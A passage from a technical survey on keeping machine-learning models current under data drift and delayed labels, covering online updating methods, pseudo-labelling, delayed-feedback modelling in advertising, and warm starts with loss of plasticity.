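| LiveUpdate | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.12 |

LiveUpdate's main reported gain of 0.04 to 0.24% includes results from versions with a fixed number of directions. The lowest figure comes from a small version on the ByteDance data, and the highest from a larger version on Criteo that needs twice as much extra memory. On Criteo and ByteDance, the gain from updating at all was about ten times the gain from switching from ordinary updates to LiveUpdate.

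It's odd that LiveUpdate beat the full update it approximates. Fresher weights may not fully explain this, because LiveUpdate was still ahead for most of a separate two-hour test in which Yu and colleagues ignored transfer times. Perhaps restricting changes to a few directions filters out noise, much as a smaller step does. The differences are also small, and Yu and colleagues report them without error bars.

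The evidence that LiveUpdate makes updates faster is stronger. With an update every five minutes, sending all changes took more than 60 minutes of transfer per hour on one data set, so the system could not keep up, while LiveUpdate needed three to five minutes of training. These tests ran on eight machines set up to imitate a production system, not on live traffic. The ten-minute buffer also limits LiveUpdate to labels that arrive quickly, such as clicks. A purchase made three days after an advertisement would reach the model only through the hourly weights.

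### A small learner beside a frozen model

A more cautious choice is to leave the large network alone and correct its output. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, do this with foundation models, which are large networks trained on many collections of time series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. Their method, ELF, adds a linear forecaster that learns from the series at hand:

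forecast = β · (foundation model) + (1 − β) · (linear forecaster)

ELF updates the linear forecaster every 200 steps with an exact formula instead of gradient steps, so it has no learning rate to tune. It sets β separately for each series, based on how well the two forecasters have performed recently and over the whole history.

The combination lowered the error by 0.1% to 52% in all 129 settings of model, data set and horizon that Lee and colleagues report. An update took 0.38 seconds on two ordinary processors. Fine-tuning one of the foundation models online took about 2,500 times as long, but ELF's forecasts were still 5.9% better on the electricity-transformer data.

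Not all of this gain comes from tracking drift. The foundation models had never seen these series, so a forecaster trained on them would help even if the data didn't drift. ELF's linear part gives old and new data equal weight, and its share of the forecast grew over time for most series, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning patterns specific to each series. A comparison with a linear forecaster trained once and then frozen would separate the two effects. The method also lets an operator restore the original model immediately by setting β to 1.

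### How FSNet and OneNet adapt

The forecasting systems FSNet and OneNet change more of the network. Leakage affected their published tests, except for the one-step results, so only those results count here.

FSNet's designers wanted each layer to react quickly without following the noise in single examples. For every layer, FSNet keeps a running average of recent gradients:

average becomes γ · average + (1 − γ) · newest gradient

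A small adapter turns this average into multipliers for the layer's weights and outputs. When recent errors keep pushing a layer in the same direction, the adapter can rescale it immediately, while the ordinary weights keep updating at their own rate.

Each layer also has a memory of 32 earlier sets of multipliers. FSNet compares a faster and a slower running average of the gradients. If they point in nearly opposite directions, a sign of a substantial change, it blends the two most similar stored sets into the current one so that it doesn't have to learn a returning pattern from scratch.

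On one-step road-traffic forecasts, *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* reports a squared error of 0.288 for the full system, 0.294 without the memory, and 0.330 when the multipliers are ordinary trainable weights. The running average of gradients therefore helped much more than the memory. The memory seems more useful on an artificial series with abrupt, recurring drift, where removing it raised the error from 1.39 to 1.73. But the paper lists identical errors for the version without memory on this series and on a second artificial series with gradual drift, which looks like a copying mistake.

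OneNet runs two forecasters side by side. One predicts each variable from its own past, and the other uses all the variables together. OneNet weights them by their past losses:

new weight of a forecaster ∝ old weight · exp(−η · its latest loss)

This rule can adapt slowly when the best forecaster changes. *OneNet* gives an example in which the first forecaster has a loss of 0 for 50 rounds while the second has a loss of 1, and then they swap. With η = 1, the first soon gets nearly all the weight, and the second needs 50 good rounds to reach equal weight. With η = 0.01, the weights change so slowly that the first forecaster has only 62% after its 50 rounds of zero loss. OneNet therefore adds a short-term correction, which a small network computes from the latest forecasts and outcome.

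The two forecasters train separately, each on its own error. If they trained on the error of the combined forecast, a forecaster with little weight would get almost no gradient and would be out of date by the time it was needed.

Most of the benefit seems to come from combining two forecasters rather than from weighting them adaptively. For one-step-ahead forecasts, a plain average of the two had a squared error within about 7% of OneNet's on all four data sets, and slightly lower than OneNet's on the weather data. Compared with FSNet alone, the plain average reduced the error by 18% on the ETTh2 transformer data and 22% on electricity consumption. An operator could reasonably start with the average and add adaptive weights only if they reduce the error in a replay of past data.

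### How much replay

Replay preserves old relations between inputs and outcomes, including those that no longer hold. Suppose the mean in the one-weight example jumps from 0 to 1, and half of every batch comes from before the jump. The weight then settles at 0.5 and stays there until newer examples have replaced the old ones in the buffer. More generally, if a share r of each batch is old, the weight settles at 1 − r. A network can fit both old and new examples if their inputs distinguish them, as with last year's car loans and this year's mortgages. But where the same input now has a different outcome, replay slows adaptation however large the network is.

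The OneNet paper reports one-step forecasting results for a convolutional network with and without replay. Replay reduced the squared error by 22% on electricity consumption and 13% on weather, but raised it by 1% on ETTh2. On ETTm1, the paper appears to have swapped the squared and absolute errors of the version without replay. With the figures swapped back, replay made almost no difference. On electricity consumption, simple replay also beat FSNet, with an error of 2.58 against 3.14.

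Part of that gain may come from less noisy training steps rather than from remembering old patterns. Replay averaged the gradients of several examples at each step, while the version without replay trained on one new example at a time. An operator can test this by filling each batch with only the most recent examples. If that works as well as replay, a short buffer is enough.

A sensible test is to rerun the updates on past data with old examples making up none, a quarter, half and three quarters of each batch, and to score common and rare cases separately. If 95% of applications are for mortgages, the overall error rate will hardly show that the network has forgotten car loans. The share of old examples can also vary by type of case. The bank can rely on new labels for mortgages, which arrive every day, and use most of the old examples for car loans that haven't come up lately.

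## Adapting before the labels arrive

No learning rate can make up for late labels, but some information arrives during the wait. The inputs of new cases are available immediately. A forecaster can check the first hours of a 24-hour forecast before the rest, and an advertiser learns of quick purchases long before it can conclude that the other clicks won't lead to any. Methods that use this early information have to assume something about what is still missing, and they fail when that assumption is wrong.

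### Guessing the missing labels

The most direct approach is pseudo-labelling, in which the operator trains on a model's predicted labels for cases whose true labels haven't arrived. A network gains little from its own predictions, though. Suppose the card-fraud network gives a new payment a 3% chance of being fraudulent. The gradient is proportional to the prediction minus the label, so if the pseudo-label is also 3%, the gradient is zero and the network doesn't change. If the operator rounds the pseudo-label to "legitimate", the update lowers the estimate further, even if the payment was fraudulent.

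The guesses therefore have to come from somewhere else. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* takes them from a slow-moving copy of the network:

copy becomes λ · copy + (1 − λ) · network

The copy averages out the noise of recent updates, but it has learned from the same late labels.

A self-supervised loss lets the network train on new data without guessing the labels. For example, the operator can show the network two altered versions of the same new photo and train it to produce similar internal features for both. This teaches the network about the appearance of new photos but doesn't teach it their correct labels.

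Test-time adaptation changes the network just before it makes a prediction. One well-known version, TENT, lowers the entropy of the predictions:

entropy = −Σ p · ln p

where the sum runs over the possible answers. A prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% to 10% has 0.33. Lowering the entropy makes the network more confident in whichever answer it already favours. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* applies the change to a temporary copy, because lasting changes severely disrupted the training on real labels.

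The paper compared these methods with plain training on late labels at equal computing cost. These are the accuracies in percent with a delay of 50 steps, on the four image streams described earlier:

| Method | CLOC | CGLM | FMoW | Yearbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no delay | 20.3 | 24.1 | 63.0 | 97.0 |
| Plain training on late labels | 12.8 | 15.3 | 57.8 | 76.5 |
| Pseudo-labels | 12.5 | 12.7 | 55.8 | 77.0 |
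| Self-supervised loss | 12.6 | 13.3 | 55.8 | 77.2 |
| Test-time adaptation | 9.5 | 9.4 | 46.0 | 78.9 |

On the first three streams, all three methods did worse than ignoring the new images. For pseudo-labels and self-supervision, the paper attributes this to the computation they need. Each of their training steps takes as much computation as two ordinary ones, and the extra ordinary steps were more useful. A result on CLOC suggests that pseudo-labels might not help even an operator with idle processors. Extra ordinary steps hardly help there at a delay of 100, as mentioned earlier, yet pseudo-labels still came out 0.2 points behind.

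Test-time adaptation lowered accuracy on FMoW by almost 12 points even though it replaced only one of every 16 ordinary training steps, so the compute it uses can't explain its poor results. An earlier version of *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* suggests that the stream violates two assumptions behind these methods: that the network is fully trained and already performs well, and that there is plenty of unlabelled data from a distribution that doesn't change. On CLOC, the network was wrong about seven photos in eight, so making it more confident mostly reinforced mistakes. Test-time adaptation ranked first only on Yearbook, where even the network trained on delayed labels was usually right.

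A change in P(y given x) needn't show in the new inputs, which also limits all three methods, however much computation they use. After an unrecorded jump in rents, for example, the network's guesses about new loan applications will still follow the old relation between x and y, and training on those guesses can only strengthen it.

### Borrowing labels from neighbours

*DT-GOL* (Wang and You, 2026) takes its pseudo-labels partly from similar cases and limits the damage from wrong guesses. It first converts the inputs to a common scale and fills in missing values. It then links each case to its nearest neighbour in a denser part of the data, and passes labels along these links from labelled cases to waiting ones. Each pseudo-label is a probability that combines the classifier's own prediction, a typical prediction for that class, and the labels of nearby cases, with less weight on the less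 certain of these.

One method uses two copies of the classifier. The persistent copy trains only on true labels, as they arrive. Before each prediction, the method makes a temporary copy of it, trains that copy on pseudo-labels (guessed labels) for the cases still waiting for true ones, and averages the two copies' predictions. It then discards the temporary copy so that wrong guesses can't build up in the weights.

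On ten real data sets, most of them small tables, DT-GOL had the lowest error or tied for the lowest on nine. Removing the pseudo-labels lowered its accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points on average. The classifiers were linear models, not deep networks.

Wang and You also used the artificial SEA stream to measure accuracy between an abrupt change and the arrival of the first labels from after it. DT-GOL averaged 63.9% in that period, about the same as OVFM, a baseline designed for ordinary labels. DT-GOL's worst drop was smaller, at 12.7 points against OVFM's 21.3. If their stream follows the usual SEA design, the change affects the rule for labelling cases but not the inputs, so the neighbours of a case awaiting its label still carry labels from the old rule. That would help explain why average accuracy didn't improve.

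### Replaying old examples that resemble the new ones

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* proposes a cheaper method that never trains on a guessed label. It uses the new inputs only to choose which old labelled examples to replay. For each new batch of photos, it works as follows:

1. The network predicts a class for every new photo.
2. For each photo, the method looks up all stored examples whose true label is the predicted class.
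3. It compares the photo with each of them by cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), where a and b are the lists of features that the network computes just before its final layer.
4. It draws stored examples at random, with chances proportional to their similarity.
5. The network trains on the drawn examples, with their true labels, in place of the newest late-labelled batch.

If three stored photos have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the method draws them with chances of 50%, 33% and 17%. To save time, it reuses the features computed when the network first processed each photo, even though the network has changed since. With 100,000 stored examples, the comparison adds less than 1% to the computation needed for a prediction.

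The paper measures success as the share of the lost accuracy that the method wins back:

recovery = (accuracy with the method − accuracy with late labels) / (accuracy without delay − accuracy with late labels)

| Stream | d = 10 | d = 50 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| CGLM | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| FMoW | 140% | 67% | 45% |

On Yearbook, the recovery was below 5% at every delay. The 140% recovery on FMoW shows that the undelayed network is not an upper limit. That network replays examples at random, and choosing them better might have helped it too. So a recovery of 100% on CGLM doesn't mean that late labels no longer matter there.

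A further test on CGLM separated the sources of the gain. With labels delayed by ten steps, ordinary training on the newest labelled batch and a random batch from the buffer reached 14.8% accuracy. Replacing the newest batch with a second random one raised this to 18.4%, and replacing it with similar examples raised it to 23.3%. With a delay of 100 steps, the figures were 13.1%, 17.3% and 22.2%. At both delays, more than 40% of the improvement therefore came from no longer training on the newest labels, which an operator can do without computing any similarities. This is probably because photos of a landmark arrive in bursts in CGLM. By the time their labels arrive, the burst is over, and training on them biases the network towards landmarks that have stopped appearing.

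That would be bad advice after concept drift, when only the newest labels describe the new relation. Similarity-weighted replay has the same weakness, since it assumes that old labels are still correct for similar inputs. It suits the bank that suddenly gets many student applications, because it would replay the student loans the bank has already made. But if fraudsters start making payments that look like ordinary shopping, it would replay old shopping payments labelled legitimate, and the model would keep learning to accept payments like them.

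The method also needs good features and a usable first prediction. The predictions needn't be very accurate, since the method worked on CGLM even though the network misclassified about three photos in four. But in Wang and You's tests, which used linear models on small tables, this kind of replay did worse overall than FOBOS, a simple online learner. On SEA it got 47% of cases wrong, against 34% for FOBOS. Buffer size seems to matter less. On CGLM, an earlier version of *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* found a difference of at most 2.5 points between buffers of 10,000 and 80,000 images.

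SOLID, a similar method for forecasting, trains on recent complete examples whose input windows resemble the current one. Zhao and Shen extended it to update all the weights continually. This version had a higher squared error than their own method, described below, in 44 of 45 combinations of network, data set and horizon.

When one outcome is rare, an operator can also make up extra examples of it, for instance by blending pairs of old frauds. Awad and Sengar tested several such methods with late labels. The made-up examples reflect how frauds looked before the delay, so they can reinforce an outdated boundary between fraud and honest payments. On real data, they gave a statistically detectable benefit in only one configuration, compared with predicting waiting cases again after newer labels had updated the model. Predicting again recovered some of the loss on drifting streams but had no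 effect on stable ones.

### Learning from half-finished forecasts

An operator can check the first value of a 24-hour forecast after one hour and the second after two. Lau and colleagues use these early values in DSOF, where a large teacher network makes a forecast and a small student network adds a correction to it.

Each new value triggers two updates. The slow update draws a few examples from a buffer of recent, fully observed ones and trains both networks on them. The fast update goes back to the forecast from one step ago, whose first value is now known. It fills in the missing values with the teacher's newest forecast, which takes the new value into account, and trains the student on the result:

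loss = (1/H) · Σ γ^(j−1) · (old forecast for step j − target for step j)²

The factor γ is below 1, so distant steps, where the targets are less reliable, count for less.

Suppose that at noon the system forecasts electricity demand of 100, 102 and 104 for the next three hours. At one o'clock the true value turns out to be 110, and the teacher now forecasts 109 and 108 for the two hours after that. The targets are 110, 109 and 108, so the errors are 10, 7 and 4. With γ = 0.5, the loss is (100 + 24.5 + 4)/3, or about 43. The update raises the student's corrections for all three hours, although only the first target is an observed value.

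*Act Now* uses the same kind of target and states the underlying assumption that a forecast from newer inputs is better than one from older inputs. This is usually true of a good forecaster, but it fails when the newest value is a fluke. If a faulty meter had caused the reading of 110, the teacher's new forecasts would probably be too high as well, and the network would train on three wrong targets instead of one. The assumption can also fail when drift has made the teacher unreliable, which is when the operator most needs help.

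*Act Now* uses a second device to train a copy of the model on complete examples, so the serving machine doesn't have to. It also keeps updating the model on the validation data, which researchers usually reserve for choosing settings, so that the model isn't stale when the test begins. The paper reports average improvements of 19.5% and 28.4%, but these include the effect of a new forecasting network.

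In 118 of 126 combinations of network, data set and horizon, DSOF had a lower squared error than the same network trained once and then frozen. It had a higher error in six, five of them on electricity consumption. A frozen iTransformer, a recent Transformer-type network, had the lowest error of all on the electricity data at every horizon tested.

How much the half-finished forecasts contribute is less clear. When H = 1 there are no missing values to fill in, yet DSOF still cut the error of a simple linear forecaster on the ETTh2 transformer data by 22%. The reduction was 25% at H = 24 and 9% at H = 48, so ordinary updating probably accounts for much of it. Comparisons with other updating methods on the same data point the same way:

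| Linear forecaster on ETTh2 | Squared error at H = 24 | Squared error at H = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2.27 | 3.39 |
| Delayed gradient steps without replay | 3.04 | 6.25 |
| DER++, a general replay method | 1.99 | 3.17 |
| DSOF | 1.70 | 3.08 |

At H = 48, replay alone produced almost all of the improvement over plain gradient steps. At H = 24, DSOF was still 14% better than DER++, but that may be because DSOF's buffer keeps only recent examples.

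The student doesn't always reduce error. With PatchTST as the teacher, DSOF's error on ETTh2 at H = 48 was 3.57 without a student and 4.47 with one. On one-step forecasts of electricity consumption, however, PatchTST's error was about 3,000 without a student and 2.2 with one. Lau and colleagues find that the student makes the system less sensitive to the learning rate, so the student is probably worth keeping when an operator can't tune the rate carefully.

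### Estimating the drift since the last label

Zhao and Shen's own method, PROCEED, looks at how the inputs have changed since the newest complete example and adjusts the weights for that change in advance. It takes four steps at each time t:

1. Fine-tune the forecasting network with one gradient step on the newest complete example, (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}).
2. Summarise that example and the current input X_t as two short lists of numbers, c_{t−H} and c_t. Their difference, δ = c_t − c_{t−H}, is the estimated drift.
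3. Feed δ to a small network called the generator, which produces a scaling factor for every input and every output of each layer, and rescale the weights.
4. Make the forecast, then undo the rescaling before the next step.

For the weight that connects input i to output j of a layer, the rescaling is

adapted weight = α_i · β_j · weight

If α_i is 1.2 and β_j is 0.9, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.54. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has about 262,000 weights but needs only 1,024 factors. The method is practical because it needs so few factors. If the summary contained 100 numbers and the forecasting network had a million weights, a generator that set every weight directly would need 100 million weights of its own.

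The factors come from the formula

(α, β) = 1 + W₂ · σ(W₁ · δ + b)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and W₁, W₂ and b are the generator's weights. W₂ starts at zero, so all the factors start at 1 and the network initially stays as it is.

Before deployment, Zhao and Shen train the generator on past examples to choose factors that lower the forecast error. They shuffle the examples and treat the difference between examples from different dates as drift, which exposes the generator to many more kinds of change than the history would contain in its original order. After deployment, the generator stays frozen and only the forecasting network keeps learning.

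PROCEED therefore assumes that a given change in the inputs requires the same adjustment as it did in the past. It can adapt to conditions the network hasn't been trained on, as long as the change from the old conditions to the new ones resembles a change in the training data. It has no basis for choosing an adjustment when the change is of a new kind or doesn't show in the inputs.

The second problem is milder in forecasting than elsewhere, because the inputs are past outcomes. If households start using more electricity in the evening, the change shows up in the next day's input window. A loan application doesn't show how other borrowers are repaying, so an operator shouldn't expect PROCEED's results to carry over to credit.

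Zhao and Shen report that PROCEED lowered the average error by 21.9% across five data sets and three forecasting networks, though part of that reduction comes from the ordinary gradient step. Compared with other online updating methods, the average reduction was 10.9%.

Li and colleagues point to a weakness in the second step. PROCEED averages its summary over all the variables before it compares past and present, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Their method, Unmix Drift, describes the old and the new inputs as mixtures of several learned components, compares the mixtures component by component, and combines the differences only at the end:

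drift = Σ w_k · (new share of component k − old share of component k)

The weights w_k are larger for components whose strength has changed more, relative to its size.

Shares always add up to one, so their changes cancel out if they are weighted equally. Suppose the strengths of two components go from 7 and 3 to 2 and 3. Their shares go from 70% and 30% to 40% and 60%, and equal weights would give a drift of −0.3 + 0.3 = 0. But only the first component's strength has changed, by (7 − 2)/(7 + 2) = 5/9 in relative terms. With a typical setting, the weights would be about 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a drift of −0.15. With two components, the drift is still zero if both change by the same relative amount, for example if one doubles while the other halves.

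Unmix Drift trains its parts in sequence so that the generator doesn't learn from summaries that keep changing. Li and colleagues report that it had a lower squared error than PROCEED in 44 of the 45 combinations of network, data set and horizon, with similar memory use and time per forecast. This is strong evidence that comparing by components helps, although a count of wins doesn't measure how much accuracy an operator would gain.

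### Adjusting features instead of weights

A forecasting network can be split into an encoder, which turns the input into a list of features z, and a head, which turns the features into a forecast. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment*, leave most of the network alone and add a correction to the features:

forecast = head(z + δ)

Here δ is the correction, not PROCEED's drift estimate. The idea is that drift often comes from a change in a hidden factor. For example, if a weaker economy keeps people from driving, traffic falls on every road. If one feature roughly tracks how willing people are to drive, shifting it is simpler than changing thousands of weights.

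The simplest version applies gradient steps to δ, using the newest complete forecast. This still lags by H steps and applies the same correction everywhere. The full method, ADAPT-Z, uses a small network to compute δ from the current features, which reflect present conditions, and the gradients of recent complete forecasts, which show the direction of recent errors. As labels arrive, ADAPT-Z also updates this network and the forecaster's last layer.

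ADAPT-Z lowered the squared error on all 13 data sets, averaged over three forecasting networks and three horizons. The reductions ranged from 0.98% for exchange rates to 12.61% for solar power, with a mean of about 5.5%. ADAPT-Z did better than DSOF, PROCEED and SOLID on every data set, and even the simplest version came second on many of them.

These gains are smaller than PROCEED's 21.9%, but the tests differ. Zhao and Shen trained on the first 20% of each data set and tested on the last 75%. Huang and colleagues trained on 60% and tested on 30%, because they consider it unrealistic to deploy a model for nearly two years without retraining it. Any updating method has less error to correct when the network was trained on more and newer data. The smaller figures are probably the better guide for an operator who already retrains regularly.

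In a further test, the correcting network was also trained on the main training data, and then all the weights were frozen. On one traffic-flow dataset, this kept 98% of the gain from continued updating, and on the ETTm1 electricity-transformer data it kept 57%. The frozen system still reacts to its recent errors because their gradients are among its inputs. This could suit an operator whose rules forbid unchecked changes to a model's weights. However, part of the gain may come from the extra training the forecaster received in the process.

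The method fails when the network has no feature for what has changed. If a new bridge redirects traffic, no shift in general willingness to drive will produce the right forecast for each road.

### Purchases that haven't happened yet

Advertisers want to predict whether a click will lead to a purchase. A purchase may follow minutes or weeks later, and advertisers get no signal when a customer decides not to buy. If they wait 30 days before labelling a click, their newest training data are a month old. If they immediately count every click without a purchase as a negative example, their estimates are too low.

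Olivier Chapelle proposed a way around this in 2014, in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*. One model estimates p, the chance that a click ever leads to a purchase. A second model estimates λ, the rate at which those purchases arrive, so that the average delay is 1/λ. Both depend on the details of the click. The probabilities of what the advertiser has seen so far are then

purchase after d days: p · λ · e^(−λd)

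no purchase after e days: (1 − p) + p · e^(−λe)

The first is a probability density. The second adds the probability that the customer will never buy to the probability that they will buy later, since either would explain seeing no purchase. Training minimises the negative logarithm of these values over all clicks, including yesterday's.

If p = 0.10 and the average delay is five days (λ = 0.2), the chance of having seen no purchase two days after a click is 0.90 + 0.10 · e^(−0.4), or 0.967. Customers who will still buy account for 0.067 of that, so a click with no purchase after two days has a 6.9% chance of leading to one. After 20 days without a purchase, the chance is 0.2%.

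The same numbers determine how much the network learns from the click. For a confirmed negative, the gradient is proportional to 0.10 − 0 = 0.10. For the two-day-old click, it is proportional to 0.10 − 0.069 = 0.031, so the weights move less than a third as far. As the click gets older, its effect approaches that of a confirmed negative.

Suppose an advertiser ignored the delay, training on all clicks from the last seven days and assuming that those with no purchase yet would never lead to one. It would measure a purchase rate of only 4.6%, less than half the true rate.

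A cruder correction is to record every click as a negative at once and add a second, positive record if a purchase follows. If 100 clicks lead to 10 purchases, this produces 110 records, and the share of positives is b = 10/110. The true rate is then b/(1 − b), or 10%. This method needs no model of the delay, but it requires a steady volume of clicks. If clicks double overnight, the negatives double immediately while the purchases still come from the earlier, smaller volume, so the formula gives 5% instead of 10%.

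Chapelle's model assumes that the delay between click and purchase stays the same. Suppose a sale with a deadline makes customers buy after two days on average instead of five, while the share who buy stays at 10%. Among 1,000 clicks that are two days old, the advertiser now sees 63 purchases instead of 33. A model that still used the old delay would estimate that about 19% of clicks lead to purchases, and the advertiser would bid almost twice what the clicks are worth. Refitting λ on recent data helps only gradually, because at first the data look the same whether customers are buying sooner or more of them are buying.

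Sales promotions recur, so an advertiser can prepare for them. In 2023, Chan and colleagues developed a method that reuses data from earlier promotions. Wang and You object that reusing history works poorly for new kinds of drift, where an old pattern can slow adaptation.

The same likelihood fits the bank's loans, because a default can show up within months while a good outcome takes the full 24. Suppose 5% of loans eventually default and 30% of those defaults appear within eight months. A loan that is eight months old and has had no default so far then has a chance of

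0.05 · 0.7 / (1 − 0.05 · 0.3) = 3.6%

of still defaulting. The bank can train on it now with that partial label, instead of waiting another 16 months. It would have to estimate the 30% from loans that are at least two years old, however. If a recession makes borrowers default sooner than they used to, the bank will at first overestimate how many of them are going to default.

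## Continuing from the old weights or training from scratch

At every retrain, the operator can continue training from the current model's weights on the latest data, which is called a warm start, or begin again from random weights. A warm start usually takes fewer training steps because the network already fits most of the examples. But the resulting network can be less accurate on new cases than one trained from scratch, even when both train on the same data.

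Saving on computing matters little to a bank that spends far more on releasing a model than on training it, but computing may be most of the cost for a company with a very large network.

### The warm-start experiment

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split a collection of labelled images at random into two halves. They trained a network on the first half until it stopped improving, then continued on both halves together. A second network trained on both halves from random weights. These are the accuracies in percent on held-out images, with the Adam optimiser:

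| Images | Model | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | ResNet-18 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | small three-layer network | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 |

Drift can't explain these drops in accuracy, because the two halves were random samples of the same images. The warm-started ResNet fitted its training data as well as the fresh one did, so poor fitting isn't the cause either. Logistic regression lost little accuracy because its loss function is bowl-shaped, so training ends at much the same weights from any starting point.

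Even a few passes over the first half of the data were enough to reduce the network's later accuracy. When Ash and Adams added the images 1,000 at a time and continued from the old weights at each step, the accuracy gap between warm-started and fresh networks widened as the data grew. They also tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates. Some warm-started networks matched the accuracy of fresh ones, but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little in common with the old ones, which suggests that further training had erased the effects of the first round.

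Old weights can still help when new data are scarce. In a further test, Ash and Adams trained a network on one collection of images, then continued training it on another. Continuing often worked better than starting fresh when the second collection was small, but often worse when it was large. They couldn't predict the size at which the result would reverse.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

A single warm start lowers accuracy by a few points. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of 2,000 successive warm starts in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a preprint first posted in 2023. Each task was to distinguish two classes of ImageNet images. The network trained for 250 passes over 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. It then began training on a new pair of classes with its old weights, except for those of the output layer, which were reset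 to zero.

Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The tasks didn't get harder, so the network had become worse at learning, which is called loss of plasticity. The drop wasn't catastrophic forgetting, because the tests covered only the current pair.

A second experiment is closer to an ordinary retrain. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time, keeping all the old images. At each stage they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The continued network was better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate by the time it had all 100. This took only 20 stages, and the training used standard aids such as data augmentation (adding cropped and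 mirrored copies of the images) and a learning-rate schedule.

### What changes inside the network

To find out why accuracy fell, Dohare and colleagues used a third data stream, made up of handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. Three things changed as accuracy fell.

Some hidden units stopped working. A hidden unit sums its weighted inputs, and the common ReLU type outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every example, the output and gradient are always zero, which leaves the unit stuck. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to a quarter of the units had stopped working this way by the end.

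The weights grew. Adding 0.01 to a weight of 0.1 changes it by 10%, but adding 0.01 to a weight of 1 changes it by only 1%. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe this as a shrinking effective learning rate. For a network whose output doesn't depend on the overall size of its weights, it is

effective rate = η / ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, and η / ‖θ‖ for Adam

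where ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter or a half, although the operator's setting η hasn't changed.

The units also became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this by effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p · ln p)

where the p are the relative strengths of the independent patterns in a layer's outputs. Four equally strong patterns give a rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the strength and three have 1% each, the rank is 1.2, and the next task starts with little to build on.

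A fourth explanation is that the loss can become flat in many directions after long training. Gradient steps make slower progress in directions where the loss has less curvature, so the network hardly learns in these flat directions. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) argues mathematically that such states last because early tasks move the weights into regions that gradient descent can't leave. For example, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so plain gradient descent never separates them, although random noise does.

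It isn't clear which of these does the most harm. A penalty on large weights reduced the loss of plasticity on the shuffled digits, even though it increased the number of dead units and lowered the effective rank. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, increased the loss of plasticity but left all three measures about the same. Adam did worst, which is a problem because many operators use it.

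Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network with a high effective rank can still fail to learn a new task. In their regression example, a network has separate features for 98 of 100 possible inputs and none for the other two, so its effective rank is 98, close to the maximum. If the new task needs different outputs only for those two inputs, every gradient is zero and the network learns nothing.

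They propose a measure based on the gradient g for the new task:

readiness = (‖g‖² / L) · ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

Here L is the current loss and V is the variance of the gradient between batches, so the measure is high when the gradient is large relative to the loss and consistent between batches. Given two saved versions of a network, the measure correctly identified which would gain more from a training step 99% of the time on a regression stream and 91% of the time on shuffled digits. Effective rank was right 70% of the time on the regression stream and 86% on the digits. The share of active units was right 67% of the time on the regression stream but only 35% on the digits, which is worse than chance.

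The networks were tiny, with two layers of five units for the regression. Readiness also requires labels from the new period. An operator who has those labels can train a fresh copy alongside the continued one and compare their accuracy directly, though this is more work.

### Ways to restore plasticity

Ash and Adams' own remedy is shrink-and-perturb, which they apply once before each retrain. In the notation of *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022),

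starting weights = λ · old weights + γ · new random weights

With λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.01, a ResNet that received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 was as accurate as one retrained from scratch each time, and trained much faster. Smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy and still saved time.

Shrinking the weights keeps most of what the network has learned but lowers the confidence of its predictions. In a simple ReLU network with three layers and no constant terms, multiplying all the weights by 0.6 multiplies the output by 0.6³, or 0.216. An answer that had a probability of 98% then has 70%. It's still the most likely answer, but the error that drives the gradient rises from 0.02 to 0.30, so old examples influence training again. The shrunken network needs retraining before use. A bank that used it right away would get badly wrong default probabilities.

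Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, replaces little-used units while training goes on:

1. After each gradient step, compute each hidden unit's usefulness and keep a running average of it:

   usefulness = |output − average output| · (sum of outgoing weights) / (sum of incoming weights)

   with all weights counted as positive. Dividing by the incoming weights favours units that can still change quickly.
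2. Among units that have existed for at least 100 steps, pick the least useful ones. At a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000, a layer of 2,000 units loses one every five steps.
3. Give each chosen unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't disturb predictions before it has learned something.

On the ImageNet pairs, this network did better on its 5,000th task than on its first. On the growing CIFAR-100 problem, it performed as well as a network trained from scratch, whereas shrink-and-perturb only narrowed the gap. It suits online updating, which has no separate retraining step at which to shrink the weights.

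Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, work on single weights and try to prevent forgetting as well:

new weight = old weight − η · (gradient + noise) · (1 − U)

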